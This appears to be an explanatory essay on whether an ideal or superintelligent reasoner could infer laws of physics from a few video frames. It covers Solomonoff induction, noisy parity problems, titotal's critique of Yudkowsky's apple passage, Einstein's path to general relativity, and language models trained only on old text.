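The length of a program depends on the language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol "g" means Einstein's equations, and general relativity would be an extremely simple hypothesis in that language. Any universal language can imitate any other with a translating program, so switching between them changes K by at most the length of the translator. Hutter calls such a constant harmless if its size is reasonable, and says that 100 is reasonable, "maybe even 2^30", but 2^500 is not.

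Ignoring a difference of 2^30 bits between languages is fair in a theory about endless sequences but not for a few frames of video, because 2^30 bits is about 146 uncompressed webcam frames. Two sensible languages that differed by anything like this much could lead to completely different conclusions about a short film. Rathmanner and Hutter would rule out languages with odd biases built in, and they suggest a computer's native machine code as a fairly neutral choice. But they admit that nobody has rigorously defined a natural language for this purpose, and they call this one of the field's outstanding problems. Translators between ordinary languages are far shorter than 2^30 bits, so the practical difference would be smaller, though perhaps still large compared with the length of a physical law.

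Both works discuss a much simpler case that shows the effect of the starting weights. Suppose there are a million ravens and a naturalist sees 1,000 of them, all black. If every proportion of black ravens was equally likely beforehand, the probability that all million are black is now only 0.1%. If the naturalist instead gave the simple hypothesis "all ravens are black" a prior probability of one half, the same 1,000 birds raise that probability to 99.9%. Solomonoff's weights favour simple proportions such as 0 and 1, so they behave more like the second prior.

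### Nobody can run the ideal reasoner

Solomonoff induction is uncomputable because some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can identify them all. The reasoner therefore can't always tell whether a program that has stopped printing will eventually produce the right output. A computer can calculate estimates that rise toward the correct weights, but it can't tell how close they are.

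The mathematician Leonid Levin proposed a computable substitute, which penalizes a program for its running time as well as its length. Each doubling of the running time adds one bit to the penalty. This makes the search possible in principle, but it is still hopeless in practice if the computer has to try programs blindly. A computer testing a billion billion programs every second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10^35, enough to cover every program up to roughly 118 bits, which is less than fifteen characters of text. Reaching 10,000 bits the same way would take nearly 3,000 orders of magnitude longer.

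Penalizing theories for computation time as well as length also changes which one scores best. If a lower score is better, a short, exact law that needs 2^200 steps to produce the data has 200 bits added to its score. A cruder rule that runs almost instantly can be 150 bits longer and still score better. A reasoner with limited computing power may therefore settle on an approximation even when the data favour the exact law.

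Despite these problems, Rathmanner and Hutter treat Solomonoff induction as a gold standard, much like perfect play in chess. No computer can search every possible game, but in 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching a much smaller tree with the help of rules of thumb. They also describe context tree weighting, a compression method that combines the forecasts of an enormous family of predictors. The number of predictors grows double exponentially with the depth of the tree, but because they share most of their parts, one compact structure gives exactly the same result as adding them all up. A large number of hypotheses is therefore not an obstacle in itself if the reasoner can deal with many of them at once.

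### A secret that 2,200 clues determine

Some problems seem to offer no such help. In the problem known as learning parity with noise, somebody chooses a secret string of 1,000 bits. Each sample consists of a random selection of about half the positions and an answer, "odd" or "even", for the number of 1s the secret has there. If the secret began 1011 and the selection were positions 1, 2 and 4, the correct answer would be "even", because there are two 1s. One answer in eight, chosen at random, is false.

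Each sample is an equation. If there were no false answers, slightly more than 1,000 samples would determine the secret, and a laptop could find it in well under a second by elimination, the school method of adding and subtracting equations until only one unknown remains.

The noise makes surprisingly little difference to the amount of data required. A report that is right seven times in eight carries about 0.456 bits, so finding the secret takes roughly 1,000 / 0.456 ≈ 2,200 samples. A few hundred more make the answer practically certain, because the true secret then agrees with about seven-eighths of the samples and every one of the other 2^1,000 or so candidates agrees with noticeably fewer. An ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would find the secret by checking every candidate.

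Elimination fails because adding equations compounds their errors. If each equation is wrong one time in eight, the sum of two is wrong 22% of the time, and the sum of ten is wrong 47% of the time. A sum of a hundred is practically indistinguishable from a coin toss.

Another approach is to pick 1,000 samples, hope that all are correct, solve them and check the result against the remaining samples. The chance that 1,000 independent samples are all correct is (7/8)^1,000, or about one in 10^58. *An Improved BKW Algorithm for LWE with Applications to Cryptography and Lattices* (2015) gives a running time whose main factor is this number. The machine running since the Big Bang would have made 4 × 10^35 attempts.

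The best-known faster method, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, collects so many samples that it can find small groups whose unknowns largely cancel, so it adds up far fewer equations. According to *The Learning Stabilizers with Noise problem* (2024), the method's running time and number of samples both grow as 2^(k / log k) for a secret of k bits. Taken literally, that formula gives about 2^100, or 10^30, for a 1,000-bit secret. The method saves computation by using far more data than the 2,200 samples that determine the answer. According to the same paper, the fastest known algorithms, classical or quantum, still take exponential time after more than a quarter of a century of study.

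It may be hard even to tell whether the data contains anything to find. *Post-Quantum Cryptography from Quantum Stabilizer Decoding* (2026) defines a problem in which the solver only has to distinguish samples generated using a secret from random coin tosses. Cryptographers assume that this is infeasible, as well as finding the secret itself.

Nobody has proved that a fast method for solving these noisy equations is impossible. *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (2024) calls this perhaps the most canonical problem with a gap between what the data determine and what a computer can find. The formal evidence it cites is a proof that methods relying only on statistical averages over the samples need exponential effort. That proof doesn't cover Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's method, which combines individual samples. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise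 LPN* (2026) describes a proof that the problem is hard if a better-understood decoding problem is hard, but it applies only where the answers are barely more reliable than coin tosses. A superintelligence might find an algorithm that everyone else has missed, but with known methods, finding the answer can take too much computation even when the data are enough to determine it.

### Physics may be easier to search than a cipher

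Cryptographers like problems of this kind because they give an attacker no clues that would shorten the search. The laws of nature were not designed to be hard to find, and human physicists found Newton's and Einstein's laws without trying 10^58 possibilities. This is the best reply to the argument from computation, and there are reasons to think it is largely right.

Newton's mechanics is false in detail but still predicts the planets very well, so a reasoner can start with a rough law of physics and improve it. In the parity problem, a nearly correct guess predicts no better than a random one. A guess with 999 of the 1,000 bits correct matches only about half of the samples, because the wrong bit flips the prediction whenever its position is in the selection.

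Earlier discoveries also narrow the search, as known laws did for Einstein, according to *Einstein's Speed*. The parity problem shows how much this can help. If someone reveals 900 of the 1,000 bits, a solver needs a batch of only 100 correct samples, which takes about 630,000 attempts and is easy for a computer. But a system that has yet to find its first law lacks this advantage, so earlier discoveries help a machine that has read widely more than a new one that has seen only three frames of video.

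Prediction is harder in some parts of physics. Chaotic systems, for instance, magnify tiny errors in the starting data. How the data are collected can matter as much as the subject. Suppose the solver can choose which positions to ask about instead of getting random ones, and each answer independently has a one-in-eight chance of being false. It can then ask about the first bit alone 25 times, take the majority answer, and move on to the next. About 25,000 questions recover the whole 1,000-bit secret with negligible computation and a better than 99% chance of getting every bit right. An experimenter who isolates one cause at a time does something similar, whereas a system that only watches through a webcam has to work with whatever mixture of causes it sees.

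## Could a reasoner find the law of gravity in a few frames of a falling apple?

Suppose a webcam records 30 frames a second and someone drops an apple at the first frame. The apple accelerates at 9.8 metres per second per second, so after t seconds it has fallen ½ × 9.8 × t² metres, which is 5.4 mm by the second frame and 21.8 mm by the third. The physicists in *That Alien Message* learn about acceleration from the second difference, x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the positions in the three frames. For the apple this is 10.9 mm before rounding, and for an object moving at a steady speed it would be zero.

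Suppose each measured position has an error of about 1 mm, which is roughly one pixel if a picture 480 pixels high covers half a metre. The second difference counts the middle position twice, which doubles that position's error. The squares of independent errors add, so the typical error in the second difference is √(1 + 4 + 1), or about 2.4 mm, which is 22 per cent of 10.9 mm. The reasoner can therefore be fairly sure that the apple is speeding up, since at constant speed a second difference of 10.9 mm would require an error more than four times the typical size.

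A reasoner with only three frames can't test whether the apple's acceleration is constant, because some constant acceleration will fit any three positions. The apple falls three times as far in the second interval as in the first, so a rule that triples the distance in each interval fits just as well. In the fourth frame, constant acceleration puts the apple 49 mm below its starting point, and the tripling rule puts it 71 mm below. Constant acceleration is a fair guess after three frames, and a fourth is enough to rule out the tripling rule.

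The calculation is generous in one respect, because it uses millimetres and seconds, while a film records only pixels and frames. An apple ten times as large and ten times as far away, falling with ten times the acceleration, would produce the same pictures. Without knowing the size of apples, the reasoner can say only that the apple's speed increases each frame by about a seventh of its width per frame.

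More frames improve the estimate quickly, if we keep the 1 mm error and ignore the air:

| Frames | Distance fallen by the last frame | Uncertainty in the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 cm | 22% |
| 5 | 8.7 cm | 5% |
| 10 | 44 cm | 0.8% |
| 20 | 2.0 m | 0.14% |

The seventeen frames after the third reduce the error by a factor of about 160, which amounts to a little over seven bits of evidence, though each frame holds 7.4 million bits uncompressed. In his 2023 investigation of the apple passage, titotal makes this point by asking what frame 21 could reveal that the first 20 had not. He accepts that one can learn an enormous amount from the first few pictures but warns against extrapolating from them. He notes that a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on is no more informative than a Game Boy camera.

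### What a two-metre drop leaves out

Constant acceleration is Galileo's law of falling bodies. Newton's much broader law of gravity is that every mass attracts every other with a force F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r², where r is the distance between them and G is a constant of nature. To find evidence for it in the film, a reasoner would need to see the force change with distance or two objects in the picture pull on each other.

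The force on the apple increases slightly as it falls. The Earth's centre is about 6,371 km below the apple, so gravity two metres up is weaker than at the ground by 2 × 2 / 6,371,000, or about 6 parts in 10 million. If gravity followed an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law, the difference would be about 9 parts in 10 million. Compared with constant gravity, the inverse-square effect shifts the apple by 0.2 thousandths of a millimetre by the end of a two-metre drop, which is less than half a wavelength of visible light.

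General relativity differs from Newton's theory by even less. The fractional correction to a fall from height h is on the order of gh/c², where c is the speed of light. For two metres that is about 2 parts in 10^16, which would shift the apple by less than the width of a proton.

If measurement errors follow the usual bell curve, one measurement provides on average about 0.72 × (shift / error)² bits in favour of a real effect over its absence. With an error of 1 mm, that gives:

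| Effect | Shift by the end of a two-metre drop | Films needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| Air resistance on a 0.1 kg apple | about 1 cm | one |
| Gravity growing stronger on the way down | 0.2 thousandths of a millimetre | about 30 million |
| Attraction between two apples half a metre apart | 5 × 10⁻¹² m each | about 2 × 10^16 |
| Relativity's correction to Newton | about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ m | about 10^25 |

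These counts assume that the reasoner measures each apple once, at the end, and already knows everything else about the film, including the exact strength of gravity. A real reasoner would need more films. Averaging wouldn't remove the error from a slightly warped lens, because it would be the same every time. In a longer film, the first departure from constant acceleration to show up would be air drag, but in three frames even that amounts to about a thousandth of a millimetre.

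### titotal's case against the apple

titotal, who has a doctorate and works as a computational physicist, interprets the apple passage more strongly than Yudkowsky worded it. On his reading, a superintelligence would put Newton's law of gravity near the top of its list after three frames, and give general relativity a decently high probability after one frame of an apple and one of grass. He concedes that Yudkowsky might have meant only that the system would write down the equations while playing with mathematics. But a monkey at a typewriter could do that too, he says, and what matters is whether the system could achieve anything with what it learned from the frames.

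Having a hypothesis, ranking it high, and being able to use it are different things. A reasoner has a hypothesis if it is among the ideas the reasoner is examining. It ranks the hypothesis high if it gives it a large share of the probability. It can use the hypothesis if it can work out predictions that help it do something. titotal's interpretation is about ranking, and his remark about the monkey is about use. Yudkowsky's sentence, read literally, is mostly about having the hypothesis.

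titotal is generous to his imaginary reasoner. He lets it decode the image file, which might be hard in itself. From two pictures of a slightly turning apple, he thinks, it could guess that the red patch is a solid object. Marks near the middle of the patch move further than marks near the rim, some disappear at one edge while others appear at the opposite edge, and nothing similar happens outside the patch. A third picture could lead it to acceleration.

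His main objection is to the step from "things fall" to "masses attract", because other explanations would produce the same film. The camera might be on a spaceship that is accelerating at a constant rate, or the ground might exert a constant force on everything. Objects might have some hidden property, like electric charge, that determines how the ground attracts them, or they might accelerate by nature unless something stops them. The spaceship is especially hard to rule out, because steady acceleration and uniform gravity have the same effects inside a small region, which Einstein made a foundation of general relativity. Only the change in gravity with height could distinguish the two, and the film would have to show a shift of 0.2 thousandths of a millimetre.

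Filming two apples makes Newton's law look less plausible, because they fall side by side at the same rate and don't visibly approach each other. titotal argues that, to someone who has never heard of the Earth, this is evidence against the idea that masses attract. To keep the idea, the reasoner would have to suppose an object outside the picture that is 25 orders of magnitude more massive than anything in it, with its centre 6 or 7 orders of magnitude further away. He thinks Ockham's preference for simple explanations counts heavily against this.

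The penalty is smaller than those numbers suggest, because a large number can have a short description. If the reasoner allows 200 possible powers of ten for the unseen mass and another 200 for its distance, specifying one of each takes about 15 bits, a penalty factor of 40,000. The planet hypothesis would rank far below "everything accelerates downwards", but a system that considers a million hypotheses might well include it. One reader of the post also replied that it isn't strange to imagine a universe larger than the picture.

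titotal's next point is that scientists have to isolate variables. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, several billion times the force between the two apples. Filming an enormous number of drops and averaging out the wind might not work either, because two apples close together change the flow of air around them, perhaps in a way that draws them slightly together. In the 1790s the English physicist Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory. He needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a rod hanging from a fine wire, and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Nobody would do this by accident in front of a webcam.

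Finally, titotal reveals that both of his test images are computer-generated. The apple comes from a video and the grass from a project in Blender, a 3D graphics program. The code behind them includes neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so a reasoner that deduced general relativity from the images would have deduced something that wasn't used to make them. A commenter added that the images could just as easily be frames from an animation whose artist didn't have to follow any physics.

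### Correcting the numbers

Some of titotal's figures are wrong. The force between two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, close to his figure of 2 × 10⁻¹². But he uses the same number for the acceleration, which should be the force divided by 0.1 kg, or about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second per second. Alone in empty space, the apples would meet in a little over a day, not the five days he gives. In ten seconds each would move about 1.3 nanometres, thirteen times as far as he says.

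He also says that Newton's theory was off by 38 arcseconds a century in predicting the slow turning of Mercury's orbit (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). That is close to the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier's 1859 estimate, but the modern figure, which relativity explains, is about 43. He says that Cavendish's rod turned through 50 millionths of a degree, but the ends of the rod, which was nearly two metres long, moved by about 4 mm, so it turned by about a quarter of a degree.

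His conclusion survives these corrections. A webcam could not detect a movement of either 0.1 or 1.3 nanometres, and Mercury doesn't appear in the frames. The correction about Cavendish's experiment does change the lesson slightly. With the right apparatus, the effect of gravity between ordinary objects is big enough to see through a small telescope. The hard part is designing the experiment, and a better mind could probably have done that sooner.

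### How much more there is in a real picture

Several people who defend Yudkowsky say titotal focuses too much on the fall. A photograph of an apple also has shadows, highlights, surface texture and perhaps drops of water that bend light. One reader thought a single image would be enough to infer three dimensions, because shading in an apple's dimples runs the opposite way from shading on its bulges. The sharpness of the shadows shows how wide the light source looks from the apple. A human programmer who knew geometry but had never seen our world might get this far by trying simple three-dimensional scenes until one reproduced the picture.

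This is a good reply for shape and light. The hypothesis that a scene contains a few solids and a lamp predicts thousands of pixels at once, so the picture can be strong evidence for it over a flat pattern of colours. The reasoner would then rank the hypothesis of a three-dimensional world highly and could use it to predict how the scene would look from a different angle.

The reasoner learns much less about what things are made of, because a webcam discards most of the spectrum. A lens or water drop that separates colours slightly could act as a crude spectrometer and recover a little of what is lost. But the camera adds noise, and its makers try to remove the colour fringes. titotal also points out that a reasoner who recovered the spectrum would still need to know about temperature to understand it.

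The blade of grass has a similar problem. How far a blade droops depends on the ratio of its weight to its stiffness. If gravity were half as strong and the grass half as stiff, the blade would bend into the same shape. titotal lists the unknowns as the density and mass of the grass and the internal forces that keep it upright, which depend on plant cells too small for a webcam to show. Yudkowsky's suggestion that a bent blade might be enough to guess general relativity is hard to defend as a claim about evidence, since the picture doesn't even determine the strength of gravity.

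titotal's use of artificial images is fair against anyone who thinks that a picture of an apple must imply one particular physics. It is weaker against the original story, where the webcam points at a real apple and the light really has travelled through air and glass. A reader also argued that a purely Newtonian world couldn't contain real apples, because their chemistry depends on quantum mechanics. titotal had anticipated this type of argument, and he says that a simulation can contain apples with any properties its programmer likes. The reader's answer was that a simulator detailed enough to show an apple would be more complicated than the laws of physics. That may be right for a full simulation, but a program that only draws an apple needs no chemistry.

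### A route through light to relativity

The most ambitious reply starts from light and leaves gravity until the end. A much later commenter on *That Alien Message*, who described the effort as that of an undergraduate not trying very hard, sketched a route from a film of a falling rock to most of modern physics:

- The motion of the rock suggests that energy is conserved. Spreading a fixed amount of energy over many particles in the least presumptuous way leads to the gas laws.
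- The same reasoning applied to light predicts that a warm object should radiate an infinite amount of energy. Physicists call this absurd result the ultraviolet catastrophe, and it hints at quantum theory.
- A blue sky contains information about the size of gas molecules, since small particles scatter blue light more than red.
- A simple force law between charges, plus the guess that physics is the same for everyone moving at a steady speed, leads to electromagnetism and special relativity.
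- The simplest picture of an atom would then collapse as its electrons radiated away their energy, which again suggests quantum theory.
- In quantum theory, a force that always attracts requires a particular kind of carrier particle, and this points towards general relativity.

The commenter admitted that finding the chemical make-up of the rock and the values of the fundamental constants seemed the hardest part.

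This is the best argument that a superintelligence would have general relativity as a hypothesis. Each step is real physics, and a system with enough time could follow it without leaving its box. But each step has alternatives, and the commenter knew which one physicists had found to be right, whereas the system in the box would have to explore them. With eight steps and four reasonable options at each, it would have to keep track of 4^8, or 65,536, complete systems of physics, which a fast enough machine could do easily.

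The system would need observations that differ between the 65,536 candidates to rank one above the rest. A long film with a blue sky, a low sun and some water might provide several and let the system drop many of the candidates, but three frames of an apple against a wall would provide very few. It would be especially hard to tell whether light has a fixed top speed, because light crosses a room in a few billionths of a second and the webcam takes a picture every thirtieth of a second.

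### Whether general relativity is simpler than it looks

The film fits Newton's theory and Einstein's equally well, so only the prior can rank one above the other. A reader of titotal's post questioned the common assumption that Newton's theory is much simpler, pointing out that general relativity also predicts an almost exactly inverse-square force and that its field equations fit on one line. For a mind as familiar with curved spaces as we are with flat ones, Einstein's theory might not need many more symbols than Newton's, and might need fewer.

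The objection is that the single line depends on many definitions. Written out in full, it becomes ten linked equations that are very hard to solve. A falling apple is easier to program with Newton's law, and easier still with a constant acceleration and no law of gravity. The reader replied that this confuses the speed of a calculation with the simplicity of a law. Physicists consider some theories elegant that nobody can simulate in general. That reply is correct, and it answers the argument about programming but not the objection about the number of definitions.

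How Newton's theory and general relativity compare depends on what else the reasoner believes. Someone who already has electromagnetism and special relativity will find Newton's force awkward because it acts instantly across any distance. For that person, general relativity is a natural next step, as it was for Einstein. A reasoner with only three frames has no reason to object to an instant force. The reader who made this argument declined to defend the three-frame claim itself.

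Another reader guessed that general relativity or quantum field theory would take less than a kilobyte of code, while a few images contain megabytes. He thought a gigabyte of video showing a falling apple, the ground and the sky could plausibly be enough for an ideal reasoner to find the laws. The size comparison is misleading for three frames, because most of those megabytes have no bearing on the choice of law and the kilobyte leaves out the bridge rules. A gigabyte of varied footage is a much more reasonable proposal, though nobody has calculated whether it would be enough.

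### If the claim is only about having the hypothesis

Yudkowsky's defenders can point out that his exact words require only that the system have general relativity in mind. On this reading titotal hasn't refuted him, and a mind far better than ours at mathematics would quite likely think of curved spacetime eventually.

Pure mathematics could supply general relativity as a hypothesis before the first frame, so the apple would contribute very little. The third frame raises the probability of general relativity, but it raises the probabilities of Newton's theory, an accelerating spaceship and a constant force from the ground by the same factor, since they all predict the same positions. The frames rule out worlds in which apples hover or drift at a steady speed, but they give a system no reason to favour general relativity over its main rivals.

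Using the theory is harder still. Suppose the reasoner guesses Newton's law correctly and has been told the scale and the frame rate. The fall gives it one number, an acceleration of 9.8 m/s², which equals G × M / R², where M is the planet's mass and R its radius. A planet with twice the radius and four times the mass would produce the same film, so the reasoner can't work out how fast a rocket must travel to escape. That speed is about 11.2 km a second on Earth, but 7.9 on a planet with half the radius and the same surface gravity. The reasoner could predict very well when an apple will land, but that requires only Galileo's law, which it could have after three or four frames.

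An early commenter on *That Alien Message* argued that even this much requires intervention. To learn what falling is, one has to drop a rock and compare it with one that wasn't dropped. titotal thinks that an AI could work much faster than human physicists from the same information but would still need the experiments. Astronomy is a partial exception, because astronomers measure the distances of stars and identify what they are made of from a small amount of light, without ever altering a star. They can do this because the light is of the right kind and because laboratory experiments had already shown which colours each element absorbs.

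titotal himself allows that his argument might fail if there were astronomical data in the background of the film. Newton's own check on the inverse-square law shows how little would be needed. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the apple is, so an inverse-square force should give it 1/3,600 of the apple's acceleration, or 0.0027 metres per second per second. Its distance and its 27.3-day orbit give 0.0027. With the size of the Earth, the Moon's distance and the length of its month, a reasoner has stronger evidence for the inverse-square law than it would get from thirty million films of the apple.

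## How much data did Einstein need, and can a language model repeat his discovery?

Newton could check his law of gravity against the Moon, but Albert Einstein had much less data when he set out to replace it. Only one measurement clearly disagreed with Newton's law. Mercury's orbit rotated 43 arcseconds more per century than the law predicted, which is roughly a fortieth of the Moon's width in the sky, accumulated over about 415 orbits. Le Verrier, who found the discrepancy, attributed it to an unseen planet near the Sun, and astronomers searched for this planet, which they called Vulcan.

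### From 1907 to 1915

In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, draws on the historian John Norton's account of how Einstein came to work on gravity. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905. It holds that the laws of physics, including the speed of light, are the same for everyone moving at a steady speed. In 1907 the physicist Johannes Stark asked him for a review article on the theory, and Einstein went through physics branch by branch to see what fitted. Electrodynamics needed no change and mechanics needed some, but Newton's gravity, a force that acts instantly, was difficult to reconcile with the theory.

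While finishing the review, Einstein realized that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity, which he later called the happiest thought of his life. This gave meaning to an old coincidence in Newton's physics. An object's inertial mass determines how hard it is to push, and its gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls on it, but nothing in the theory explains why the two should be equal. Newton had used pendulums to find that they were equal to one part in a thousand. Laplace improved this to one part in ten million, and the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös to one part in a billion.

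By 1912 Einstein had a theory of unchanging gravitational fields, in which gravity bends light and slows clocks. He lacked the mathematics to go further, so he turned to his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician in Zurich who knew Riemann's geometry. They came very close to the right equations but dropped them after wrongly concluding that they didn't reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. Their 1913 replacement was ten complicated equations with no clear geometric meaning. Einstein defended it for two years, but it failed on Mercury's orbit and on rotating objects. In November 1915 he went back to his earlier idea and sent the Prussian Academy a paper a week for four weeks. The third gave the right figure for Mercury's orbit, and the fourth contained general relativity.

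More measurements would probably not have shortened those two years by much. A mind that made fewer mistakes in algebra and assumptions would have.

### Why both sides claim Einstein

People who think reasoning can go beyond the available data have a strong case in general relativity. Zahavy quotes the physicist Roger Penrose, who wrote that "there was really no need for it on observational grounds". Astronomers confirmed the theory in 1919, when they measured starlight passing the Sun during an eclipse and found that it bent as far as the theory had predicted.

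Even Mercury's orbit supplied little evidence, measured in bits. Suppose a theory of gravity picked at random was equally likely to shift the orbit by any amount up to 100 arcseconds a century in either direction. Its prediction would fall within 5 arcseconds of the true figure one time in twenty, so a match that close provides about 4.3 bits. The range is invented, but one ten times as wide would add only 3.3 bits.

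The opposing argument is that Einstein inherited the results of a great deal of earlier data. Special relativity grew out of Maxwell's equations, which summed up decades of experiments with magnets and currents. Establishing that inertial and gravitational mass are equal took two centuries of increasingly careful measurement. A match to one part in a billion gives about 30 bits of evidence against any theory that lets the ratio of the two masses take other values. But it gives no evidence against Newton's theory with the added rule that the two masses are equal, and that rule takes only a few bits to state. Einstein's contribution was to think that the rule needed an explanation.

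Special relativity has the same mixture. In 1887 Michelson and Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and found nothing. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts how Michelson and many others continued to believe in the ether. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through it shrink by just enough to hide the effect, while Einstein's theory needed no ether. The experiment's result fit both explanations, so it is a good historical case of underdetermination.

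Both sides are right about Einstein. One counts only the data that arrived after 1907, which was very little, and the other counts everything physicists had measured before. His case is good evidence that a superintelligence could discover a lot from almost no new observations if it already knew the physics of 1907, but not that it could do so without that physics.

### The Einstein test

At an AI meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a system on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity. According to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026), he expects a system to pass this test within the next decade. *El test de Einstein* also notes that nearly all human beings would fail. Failing would therefore not show that a machine is less intelligent than people in general.

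Einstein published the idea that acceleration mimics gravity in the 1907 review and used it again in a 1911 paper on the bending of light. A library that runs to 1911 therefore contains this idea, and a model trained on it would only have to find the geometry and finish the theory. Testing whether a model could come up with the idea itself would require a library that stops by 1906.

The bending of light would be a good test of whether a language model can repeat Einstein's discovery. Reasoning from his 1911 paper gives a little under 0.9 arcseconds for a ray that grazes the Sun, and the finished theory gives about 1.75. Nobody had measured the bending in 1911, so a model trained only on text from before then could not have worked backwards from the answer. Mercury's 43 arcseconds are weaker evidence of a discovery because that number had already been published. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve"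 Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), an essay by a theoretical physicist, makes the same distinction about Einstein's own work, calling the Mercury result a "postdiction", though an impressive one because Einstein adjusted nothing to get it.

In May 2026 five researchers in Canada, Israel, Denmark and the United States published a fuller protocol for such a test:

- The developers submit the system's design and training procedure before they know which discovery it will face.
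- A committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough and assembles everything known before it, with nothing later. The system may train on this collection and consult it during the test.
- The testers describe the puzzles that scientists of the time faced, taking care not to highlight the clues that turned out to matter.
- A team acts as research assistant. If the system asks for an experiment that people could have done at the time, the team supplies the result. If the equipment did not exist, the system may design its own approach, and the team arranges the experiment.
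- The run ends when the system gives an answer or gives up. It passes if the answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

The proposers do not specify how much time and computing power the system gets, or how many discoveries it must repeat to pass. Their test is more generous than Hassabis's in one way, because the system can order experiments and so isolate one cause at a time. It therefore tests whether a machine can do science, whereas Yudkowsky's claim is about a machine that sees very little data and requests no more.

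### Models trained on old text

Several groups have trained language models only on old writing, and Michael Hla has tried something close to the test with his model, GPT-1900. It has 3.29 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and learned from about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of pre-1900 text. Hla then trained it further on physics books and on questions and answers about physics.

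The last stage used reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that earn a reward. The model received observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, the glow of hot bodies and radioactive decay, and had to reason about why the old theory failed. The model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* reports a physics score of 0.58 without giving the scale or the grading criteria, and describes a later version, v11, as the best. The score comes from the point in training where the evaluation peaked. Choosing that point using the same problems that produce the score tends to inflate it, so the model would probably score lower on new problems.

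Hla also made *GPT-1905*, a model of the same size trained on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers from before 1905. Its training text includes Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity, so it would be a natural starting point for testing whether a model can discover that theory. A test on general relativity would need later training text, or the model would have to discover both theories in a row.

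The largest of these models is Talkie, by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing talkie* that it has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Its makers cite Hassabis's question as a research aim, but Talkie can't answer it, because general relativity was in the newspapers by 1930. They have instead measured how surprising later events are to the model, and whether it can write new Python programs after seeing a few examples.

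TypewriterLM stops at 1913, which is closer to what Hassabis had in mind. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained its 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 onwards. Nearly 98 per cent of this came from books in Harvard's library. The papers of the Royal Society, Britain's scientific academy, made up 0.13 per cent. Luo and colleagues also compared the models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, most with four possible answers:

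| Model | Parameters | Training text | ARC-Easy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | to 1900 | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1700 to 1913 | 43.3% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | to 1930 | 55.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | to 2019 | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | to 2025 | 77.4% |

Random guessing would score about 25 per cent. The questions use modern wording, which puts the older models at a disadvantage. Still, a model that gets more than half of a school science quiz wrong is unlikely to rediscover Einstein's theory of gravity.

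A group at New York University Abu Dhabi restricted the data instead of the text. WAM's *NYU Abu Dhabi study shows AI can rediscover fundamental physics laws* (2026) reported that fairly simple AI techniques could recover the patterns behind dozens of particles from measurements from the 1950s and 1960s, without relying on the mathematics that physicists had used at the time. But physicists had already chosen which particles and properties to tabulate, and a pattern is much easier to find in dozens of particles than in one planet's anomalous orbit.

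### What a failure would show

A failure by any of these models would show very little, because they learn from far less text than modern frontier models do. Too little old text survives in digital form to train a model of frontier size, so nobody knows how well one trained only on old text would do.

Another problem is that all three corpora are in English, while Einstein published in German and the calculus that Grossmann taught him came from a paper in French by two Italian mathematicians. An English reader could find Riemann's lecture, which William Clifford translated for *Nature* in 1873, but would miss much of the discussion that led from it to general relativity in 1915. A fair test would need a multilingual corpus that includes many physics journals.

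### What a pass would show

If a model passed, the first suspicion would be that it had already seen the answer. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie correctly names the American president of 1936, so its training data must include later text. A smaller model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 sometimes prints "Digitized by Google". Library stamps, editors' notes and web addresses add later information to old books. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, explain that Talkie's makers avoided using software built on modern AI to turn scanned pages into text, because it can insert present-day facts into an old page.

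Training a model to answer questions can also leak later knowledge into it. Talkie's makers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its replies and trained it on invented conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing replies to use only words from the relevant historical passage and a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". Even so, Claude Opus wrote the questions for their first thousand examples, which human reviewers then checked. To test their model, they measured how surprising 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 were to it. Surprise rose for events after the cutoff, as it should, but stayed roughly flat for a modern model.

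Yakura and colleagues warn that telling a modern model to pretend the year is 1911 doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example involving relativity. A model with 20 billion parameters had to say which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the evidence in three historical episodes and two invented ones. It was right 87 per cent of the time when it saw the real names, but only 48 per cent, about chance, when the researchers renamed everything. Relativity was the exception and stayed at 100 per cent, because the model could recognise the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) whatever the symbols were called. On the other four episodes, it got 17 of 48 renamed trials right.

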